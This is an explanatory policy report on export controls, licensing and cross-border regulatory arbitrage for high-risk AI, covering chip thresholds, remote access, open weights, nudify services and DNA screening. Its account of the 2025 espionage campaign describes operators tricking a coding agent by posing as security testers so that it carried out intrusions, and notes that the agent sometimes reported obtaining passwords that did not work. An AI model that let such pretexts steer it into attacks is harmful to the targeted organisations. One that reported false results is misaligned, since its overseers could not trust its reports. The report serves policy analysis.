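# Export Controls, Licensing and Aligned Regulation Against Cross-Border Misuse of High-Risk AI

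## How states control technology that crosses borders

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send a listed item, or any item for a listed use, abroad. The modern US system dates from 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Wartime legislation soon added civilian goods (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Almost every part of artificial intelligence (AI) fits that description. The US government has extended export controls to AI in stages, starting with the chips that train AI models, then adding online access to two finished models in June 2026 and computing power that customers rent from abroad in November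 2026.

### The chain from chip to use

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs a model, and a model depends on supplies that may come from several countries. The supply chain starts with specialised chips, which are physical goods shipped across borders. Once a buyer abroad has a chip, the exporting state cannot retrieve it. The state can still forbid resale and delay the next delivery, but both measures depend on someone noticing where the chip went.

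Many AI companies do not own the chips they use. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, might buy chips and rent them to a company in China, which sends in data and programs over a network and receives the results. This arrangement, called remote access, lets the customer use the chips without possessing them. A government with power over the data centre can order it to drop the customer at any time, but the customer keeps whatever it has trained by then.

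A trained model consists of numbers called weights, stored in a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. A state can guard the file while the developer keeps it on its own servers, but not once it is published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and that users can get round its safeguards by training it further. Joe Khawam, a lawyer, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control on publication and that export controls then work only at other chokepoints.

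The leading American developers mostly keep their models' weights and sell online access. A user abroad sends a request to a server in the United States, which runs the model and returns an answer. Tech Policy Press notes that this differs from ordinary exports because the capability crosses the border while the weights stay in the country. Access is also the easiest part of the chain to withdraw. When the US Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic in June 2026 to shut foreigners out of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company took both offline worldwide within hours. It could not take back the answers users already had, and a rival who collects enough answers can train another model on them, a practice known as distillation.

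The last stage is use. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. By this stage there is no export to stop, so states must rely on criminal law, and the attacker may be in a country that will not cooperate.

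A state loses control of anything that is transferred, including chips, files and answers, but it can still control services that someone within its jurisdiction must keep supplying.

### Two meanings of "high-risk AI"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "high-risk" as a legal category and assigns it mainly by field of use. Even a crude program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers falls into the category, because a mistake can deny somebody a job or a loan, and its supplier has to test and document it. In debates about security, "high-risk" describes a model that can help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack, make a biological weapon or cause other large-scale harm, even if the model has none of the uses on the EU's list. This report uses "high-risk AI" in the security sense from here on, because export controls deal with capability.

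There is decent evidence that such models exist. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that in the summer of 2025 four leading developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) each acknowledged that their best models often outdid human experts in biology. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model of July 2026. The testers ran it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to cross and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and crossed the whole network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, which the testers ran with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

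### From listing to penalty

The American system matters most for AI, and its basic procedure is fairly typical. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List. Before BIS adds an "emerging" technology to the list, the 2018 act requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) treats these considerations as the test that any listing of AI has to meet.

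Every item on the list has a classification number, a technical description and a stated reason for control. An exporter compares its product with the descriptions, which for AI chips are largely performance figures. If the product matches one, the exporter checks whether the reason for control applies to the destination country and whether an exception covers the sale. A product that matches no description can usually be exported without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use is a problem.

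If the sale does need a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and a clock starts:

- Within nine days BIS must act on the application, for instance by granting it, notifying the applicant of denial, asking for more information or referring it to other departments.
- The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and its silence counts as having no objection.
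- If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the president.

All steps before the president's decision should take no more than 90 days, though certain actions, such as requests for information, can pause the count. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, the standing instruction on how officials should treat a class of applications. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale on its merits. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, which comes close to a ban. BIS must explain a refusal, and an applicant can sometimes overturn it by showing that a comparable product is readily available from a non-US source.

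In 2021, according to Fergusson and colleagues, a criminal conviction could bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both, for each violation. The civil fine could reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a company that shipped $4 million worth of servers without a licence risked a civil fine of up to $8 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export. FedEx sued over its liability for parcels whose contents it could not fully check, but according to Cremean it lost both at trial and on appeal.

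### Reaching beyond the list and beyond the border

A control list cannot cover every harmful sale, and an item can change hands many times after export. American law has tools for both problems, and most disputes over AI export controls involve at least one of them.

An **end-use control** requires a licence for an item because of what it will be used for and who will use it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for example, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre it knows will supply a significant volume of computing to a company headquartered in China. In this body of law, "knowledge" includes what the seller had reason to know, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

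Exports to foreign organisations on the **Entity List** need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A distributor in Singapore, for example, needs one to sell controlled American chips to a listed Chinese laboratory. According to Cremean, the list had 130 entries for Chinese companies with military affiliations in 2018 and 532 in 2022.

An **is-informed letter** lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without issuing a general rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter is confidential. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 took this form, and BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. BIS can act quickly this way because it skips the public consultation that normally comes before a rule, but this also means that people outside the company may never learn what standard it applied.

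A **re-export** is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and US law can still apply to it. A Malaysian firm that resells American servers to a Chinese buyer may need permission from the US government as well as its own. The requirement also covers many foreign products with American parts, generally when controlled US content exceeds 25 per cent of the product's value. For a machine worth $10,000, that means more than $2,500 of controlled American components.

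The **foreign direct product rule** goes further and covers certain goods with no American content if they were made with US technology or equipment. Under the rule, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, needed US permission in 2020 to obtain chip-related technology made with American software, even from sellers outside the United States. The rule reaches very widely because nearly every advanced chip depends on some American tool. Companies in allied countries may therefore have to trace their supply chains several layers down to learn whether American law applies to them.

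A **deemed export** is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who opens controlled design files for a colleague with Chinese citizenship has therefore exported them to China. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, permanent residents of the United States are exempt. Object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, is also exempt, which bears on whether access to a running model is an export at all. The rule matters to AI laboratories because they employ many foreign nationals. BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, and about 44 per cent concerned Chinese nationals.

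### China's two legal bases

China controls exports under two bodies of law. The older is a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. It is based on the Foreign Trade Law and regulations on technology trade, and it covers know-how but mostly excludes goods made with it. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), requires exporters to register their transfers until the revision takes effect. It covers selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing its use abroad, and changes of control that make the owner a foreign party, so a takeover can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country.

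凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry plans to ban the export of 14 technologies, including AI-driven generation of malicious code, and to require licences for 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The ministry says it is worried that non-state groups could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure. Yet it also plans near-automatic permission for companies that publish AI technology as open source, even though such a release cannot be reversed. This permission would presumably cover only the technologies that need a licence, since the others would be banned. Technology already in the public domain would stay outside the catalogue.

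The newer basis for China's controls is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. It covers dual-use, military and nuclear goods, services and technology, and is much more like the American system. *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020) gives the text in English. The law provides for a control list, a licence procedure and a list of restricted foreign buyers. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the item may endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. The authorities can put an unlisted item under temporary control for up to two years. The law also treats the supply of a controlled item by a Chinese citizen or organisation to any foreigner as an export. The law firm Pillsbury (2020) compares this rule to the American deemed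 export rule, but says it covers a broader range of items.

An exporter who sells 2 million yuan worth of controlled goods without a licence faces a fine of five to ten times that amount, or 10 to 20 million yuan. The law also authorises countermeasures against countries that "abuse" export controls, and Beijing uses the law in political disputes. In July 2026 MOFCOM (2026) put 14 EU entities on the restricted list the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia.

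### Permission to export and permission to release

An export licence covers transfers to foreign recipients. The same product can usually circulate freely at home, so export licensing does not stop an American from misusing an American model. Under a system of licences to develop or release models, an authority decides whether a developer may train a model or put it on the market, and a refusal applies to domestic and foreign customers alike. However, this system does not bind developers in other countries.

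In mid-2026 the United States had only a voluntary review of AI models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary it was, since Anthropic took part and still faced export controls on the same models. The order restricted access by foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. The export control thus had the effect of a release ban, without the published criteria one would expect of a release licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible but argues that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

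### Why act at the source, and what limits it

The case for acting early in the chain is largely that there are far fewer actors to watch at that stage. By Cremean's figures, three friendly countries make 94 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment (the United States 47 per cent, Japan 30 per cent and the Netherlands 17 per cent). Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of frontier computing power. At the other end of the chain, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that one full AI attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. Officials can monitor a few equipment makers but not everyone who could afford such an attempt, and police identify suspects only after the damage is done.

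However, most of what a control would stop is legitimate. The biological knowledge that worries Bloomfield and colleagues also helps laboratories develop new therapies, and a model that finds software flaws is as useful for patching them as for exploiting them. The 2018 US act allows controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy and only as far as necessary. The November 2026 chip rule accordingly exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits, that many controls on software would not work, and that any new ones should be narrow. That 2025 judgement is mostly about rivalry with China, so it carries less weight for misuse by criminals or terrorists. In either case, a chip or a model looks the same whether or not the buyer is honest, so the licensing officer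 has to decide from the buyer's name and declared purpose, either of which may be false or may change after delivery.

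## How gaps between national rules allow misuse

A buyer who expects a refusal in one country can try another. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing where to act, buy or supply because the rules there are weaker. Much of it is lawful, as when a company registers in a country with low taxes. Someone who wants to misuse AI can use regulatory arbitrage in four main ways, each of which depends on a different gap between national laws.

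### Four routes round a national rule

The simplest way to evade a national ban on a service is to use a supplier in a country that allows it. The supplier can serve customers over the internet without having an office or bank account in their country. This makes the ban hard to enforce, because a state can usually enforce its law only against sellers who have people, property or business within its reach.

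A buyer can also purchase through an intermediary country if the seller's country judges a sale by where the customer is and the customer's country does not control what the customer then does with the purchase. This applies to services as well as to resold chips. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that companies from countries where it does not sell, including China, were still using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) sets an ownership test that bars any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. A Singapore firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese parent loses access. A firm with a 45 per cent Chinese shareholder passes the percentage test, but Anthropic can still refuse it if the ownership structure gives control in some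 other way. The test is Anthropic's own sales policy, so competitors do not have to adopt it.

Remote use of chips can escape regulation because the law treats goods and services differently. A state may require a licence to ship a chip but not to let a foreigner run programs on it, and the country hosting the data centre may regulate neither. The user's own state may forbid the activity, but its police then need evidence from a server abroad.

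Downloading is the hardest route to close afterwards. If one state lets developers publish model weights that another would require them to keep private, people in the stricter state can download them anyway. Regulators then have no supplier to license or cut off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free tools now let people run compressed versions of such models on consumer hardware, where cloud providers can't monitor them.

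### A small model of the weakest rule

Simple arithmetic helps show when a strict national rule is worth having. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate real costs.

Suppose a misuser can act from any country and picks the cheapest. Each country's rule imposes a cost *r*, which stands for delay, expense and the risk of getting caught. Going there imposes a further cost *m*, for example for setting up a company or finding a reseller. The barrier the misuser actually faces is the lowest total over all countries:

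effective barrier = min (*r* + *m*)

The misuser starts in a strict country, where *r* is 100 and *m* is zero. There is one lax country, where *r* is 10 and *m* is 20.

| Situation | Cost of staying | Cost of using the lax country | Effective barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 30 |
| Strict country doubles its rule | 200 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 30 |
| Lax country raises its rule to 60 | 100 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 80 |
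| Lax country raises its rule to 90 | 100 | 90 + 20 = 110 | 100 |
| Moving cost rises to 70 | 100 | 10 + 70 = 80 | 80 |

Doubling the strict rule does not affect the misuser, but it doubles the burden on honest users at home. Raising the lax rule by 50 raises the misuser's barrier by 50. The strict country can get the same result alone by using re-export controls, ownership tests and website blocking to make the lax country harder to use. None of the strict country's measures affect a misuser who already lives in the lax country and can get everything there. That person's barrier stays at 10 unless the lax country tightens its rule, which would raise it to 60 or 90.

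The model is related to an older one in economics. A public good benefits everybody, whether or not they paid for it, and economists usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of what people contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered other rules, including a "weakest-link" rule under which the amount available equals the smallest contribution. Protection against misuse follows that rule exactly when moving between countries costs nothing. When moving costs something, strict countries keep a margin of safety equal to that cost.

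Hirshleifer found that the undersupply of public goods is much milder under the weakest-link rule. People supply too little of most public goods because they rely on the efforts of others, but under this rule nobody can do that, since the smallest contribution sets the total for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the idea on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

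This optimism probably does not carry over to national rules on AI, because it depends on countries with weak rules being harmed by them. A country that hosts a service whose victims live abroad collects the revenue and bears little of the harm. Some governments also cannot afford a capable regulator, even if they want one.

The model fails in at least three situations. First, if only a few suppliers exist and all of them are in strict countries, there is no lax country worth moving to, and a single government's rule can bind everybody. Second, some rules follow the item, so moving does not escape them. American re-export controls work this way, and so does the EU's AI Act, which also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output intended for use in the Union (*Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). Third, a company, unlike a criminal, may earn much of its income from a large lawful market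 in a strict country. It would lose that income by leaving, so its moving cost may be enormous.

The model also assumes that misusers compare all their options. A professional might do so, but a schoolboy who wants to misuse a classmate's photograph may give up at the first obstacle, in which case even a weak national rule prevents some harm.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 campaign used AI remotely, through accounts for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and did not need a copy of the model. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets and approved the major steps, and left most of the tactical work to the model.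 In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. The operators posed to the model as employees of security firms who were testing defences. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The case is weaker evidence of regulatory arbitrage than it first appears. American law at the time required no licence for online access to a model, so the only American barrier was Anthropic's own policy of not selling in China, which it had tightened less than two weeks before it detected the campaign. Anthropic's report does not explain how the group obtained its accounts, so it is unclear whether the attackers went through an intermediary country or lied about who they were. They also did not need a country with lax hacking laws, because their own state sponsored them and they faced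 almost no risk of punishment at home, whatever its laws.

It mattered that the model came from a single supplier, because Anthropic could ban the accounts as it found them, over about ten days, without the cooperation of any foreign government. This is an example of the "few suppliers" exception, which is eroding. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same way of operating in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download attack software that supplies much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself. In one criminal operation, the attackers used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks, which requires no gap between national laws.

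Open-weight models weaken the exception further, since a user whom every American developer has banned can still download one. In July 2026, switching to one meant a real loss of capability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, scored 32 per cent on a test of its ability to exploit 41 recent software flaws, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the strongest closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41. In the model above, this loss of capability is part of the cost of moving, and it shrinks with each better open-weight release.

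### Services that make sexual images of real people

"Nudify" services turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image. They are less dangerous than an attack on critical infrastructure, but they provide much better evidence of what happens when one country tightens its rules, because there are many suppliers and several regulators have tried this. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 of these websites, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. On 1 April 2026, 163 of them appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom, and only two of those checked that users were adults.

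Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found nine of the ten leading sites still online on the first afternoon of the ban. The article adds that the one site no longer online was governed by Estonian law.

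One afternoon is too short to judge a ban, but the pattern is what the weakest-link model predicts. The same count recorded over 38 million visits to the ten sites in October, including more than six million from the EU. A site that abandoned Europe would lose only about a sixth of its visits, so lawful access to the EU market is a weak incentive to comply.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires sites with pornographic content to use effective age checks to keep children out. Ofcom (2025) fined the company behind one nudify site £50,000 for having no such checks and another £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. The company had blocked British internet addresses soon after the investigation began.

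Ofcom has collected little of the money it has fined providers under the act. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, for all kinds of breaches, totalling more than £7 million. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's online safety director, Griffiths (2026), reported that two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that sum. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the people and assets abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

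Ofcom can also ask a court for an order that cuts off a site's income or blocks the site, but only while the breach continues. A site can end the breach by blocking British users, then let them back in at any time. Griffiths suggests allowing orders in advance and orders that automatically cover copies of a site at new addresses. Both proposals would make the lax country less useful to such sites, so they are more promising than larger fines that nobody pays.

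Australia has the best results. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company whose three "nudifying" services were receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and the company withdrew from the country. In spring 2026 the regulator turned to a provider based in Argentina that had ignored its earlier approaches. It gave the company 14 days to introduce protections for children and threatened civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million and removal from search engines (eSafety, 2026). eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reports that three more services then blocked Australian users, and that the seven most used in the country had all either withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

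A middle-sized country can therefore get foreign suppliers to change their services, at least when the change is easy to make. The Australian rules required age checks, and the British company's three services returned under a new owner with those checks in place. Adults could presumably still use them to make images of people without their consent. Some Australian users may also have switched to the Argentine service, where Australian traffic rose sharply over roughly the six months in which the British company's services withdrew, although eSafety does not give a reason for the rise.

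*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an American study, looks at displacement more carefully. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that makes it a crime to publish such images, and a week later one of the best-known sites for sharing them closed. The study followed three other sites for 48 weeks around these events. It used the volume of ordinary pornography on each site to estimate how much fake material people would have posted if neither event had happened. Actual posting ended up at or above the estimate on all three sites.

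The study cannot separate the effects of the bill and the closure because they came too close together, and on one site the rise began before either. It also measures movement between websites, not between countries. Still, its findings suggest that a new law and the loss of a major site are not enough to reduce the total.

A regulator might do better to pursue the companies that such services rely on, because large platforms, unlike the services' operators, have offices and revenue in the countries that object. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 of these tools since 10 September 2025. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the tools from spreading.

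### Orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to use a model's advice on biology to hurt people still needs physical material, and companies that make DNA to order can help stop them from getting it. These companies can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but whether they must do so depends on the country.

Under the American framework of 2024, laboratories with federal research money were to order only from suppliers that screen, wherever those suppliers are, but the framework put no such duty on other buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain's guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a binding duty, which would need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

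These differences make the effectiveness of screening depend almost entirely on the least careful supplier. A customer refused by every supplier that screens carefully can still order from one that does not, and the parcel is small enough to post. The American approach partly addresses this by using a large lawful market to influence suppliers abroad. A foreign company that wants orders from American universities has a reason to screen all its customers. The approach has less effect on suppliers that do not need those orders, and a misuser would look for one of them. It is hard to know how often refused customers buy elsewhere, because suppliers under a voluntary scheme have no general duty to report refusals.

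### Do companies and misusers relocate?

There is little evidence that strict rules drive AI abroad, though politicians and companies often assert it. None of the studies below tracks AI developers or misusers across a border before and after a rule changed.

OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this, using China as a counterexample. China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed a security assessment. Baidu accepted the delay, as expected of a company with most of its customers in China, so the example is weak evidence of how a start-up that could incorporate anywhere would respond.

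Griffiths writes that some smaller online services have deliberately structured themselves to avoid enforcement, for instance by incorporating where companies must disclose little to the register. Anthropic reports similar behaviour among customers, with Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. Neither source gives numbers, and a company may have chosen its place of registration before the rule in question existed.

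Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access pushes demand towards offshore providers, smuggled chips and unsupervised use. His evidence includes a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is a good reason to doubt that bans work by themselves, but it concerns employees evading workplace rules rather than people exploiting differences between national rules.

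The closest comparison comes from finance, where *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new crypto tokens shifted to Europe after a warning from American regulators in July 2017. It gives good reasons to expect a shift, because issuers could sell worldwide from anywhere, moving probably cost them little, and Europe did not tighten its own rules at the same time. A nudify site has much the same freedom, but a leading AI developer has far less because it needs specialised staff and very large data centres.

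## Which chips need an export licence

Chips are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to license, because customs officers can count them and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips but relies on Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, to make them.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS justified controlling advanced chips on the grounds that training a leading model takes a large cluster of them. A model's design is often public or fairly easy to copy, but the model produces nothing useful until a developer trains it, so a country without those chips may know how to build a leading model and still be unable to do it.

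This reasoning applies better to governments and large companies than to criminals. One server with eight advanced chips can run many open-weight models, and controls aimed at bulk purchases are unlikely to stop a determined group from getting one. BIS introduced the first chip controls in October 2022 to stop foreign military and intelligence services from building AI for weapons modelling, military decision-making and mass surveillance.

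### How to classify a chip

AI chips have the classification number 3A090 on the Commerce Control List. The thresholds and formulas appear in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes the results comparable. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest TPP counts. Data sheets may also quote a faster speed for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros, but the rule uses the "dense" speed, measured without skipping.

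Performance density relates TPP to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area (in square millimetres)

A chip falls into one of two groups if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

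The stricter rules apply to 3A090.a chips. An exporter of a 3A090.b chip for data centres may qualify for a licence exception. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. This exemption covers many gaming cards.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, is easy to classify:

1. It performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second.
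2. Its TPP at 16 bits is 989 × 16 = 15,824.
3. At 8 bits it performs about 1,979 trillion operations, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. This is slightly higher, so it is the figure that counts.
4. The result is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the H100 belongs in 3A090.a whatever its density. (With an area of 814 square millimetres, its density is about 19.)

Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, falls just below the limits. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, under the 2,400 in the third row of the table. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, under the 3.2 in the last row. The H20 is therefore outside 3A090, but in April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence for it anyway.

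### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2025

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure close to total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It also made a similar version of the H100.

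BIS closed this gap a year later in a rule also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the data-exchange test, so performance alone was enough for a chip to be controlled, and added a test for performance density. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have stayed under 4,800 by selling smaller chips and letting customers connect more of them.

The 2022 chip controls covered China and Macau. The 2023 rule extended them to all countries under a US arms embargo, and to others that the United States considers a security or missile risk, apart from certain partners. The licence requirement also depended on ownership, so a company headquartered in China needed a licence wherever it operated. By default, officials were to deny licences for China and other embargoed countries and approve them for most other destinations.

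Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule and that cautious firms would refuse lawful sales. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also defended acting quickly in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But acting quickly also left a loophole for the A800 that lasted about a year.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. Besides controlling some model weights, it required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. In practice it sorted countries into three tiers:

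- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 gives about 50,000 chips.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a near-total ban.

Data-centre companies that met security requirements could apply for their own chip allocations, which would not count against the host country's cap (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). This gave companies a reason to adopt American security standards. The rule also let a buyer outside the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, far more than a criminal group would need.

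Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. According to the research company Kharon, BIS scrapped it 48 hours before the deadline and called it burdensome. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

However, the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which confused exporters. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad from one section of the regulations to another, so exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed that it had not, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

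BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to the country groups covered in 2023 and to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies in those five countries.

### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

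The foreign direct product rule brings a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan under American law even if the chip never enters the United States. For advanced chips, the rule has two parts, which appear in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

The "product scope" covers chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds and are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. In practice, that is nearly every chip above the thresholds. The "destination scope" used to cover only certain groups of countries, but the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, and BIS kept that extension in November 2026. A shipment of these chips from Taiwan to an ordinary Japanese buyer is therefore subject to American law even though it needs no licence. If the buyer later wants to resell the chips to China, it must apply to BIS for a licence.

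The rule is harder to apply when a factory makes a chip for a designer it does not know well. The factory can estimate the chip's transistor count by measuring it, but may have to take the customer's word for how fast the chip is. In 2023 BIS told factories to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory chips stacked together).

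Since January 2025, BIS has required chip factories to presume that any processor they make with modern methods belongs in 3A090.a. A factory can overcome this presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised certifies the chip's TPP and density, or if the factory itself or an approved packaging company certifies that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The factory estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors it can fit on a square millimetre by the chip's area. At 120 million per square millimetre, for example, a 200-square-millimetre chip counts as 24 billion and passes. A product that combines two of these chips counts as 48 billion and fails, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large processor in half. An honest designer of a large but slow chip now has to get approval or find an approved partner. The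 November 2026 rule narrowed these options further for some designers.

### Case-by-case sales to China

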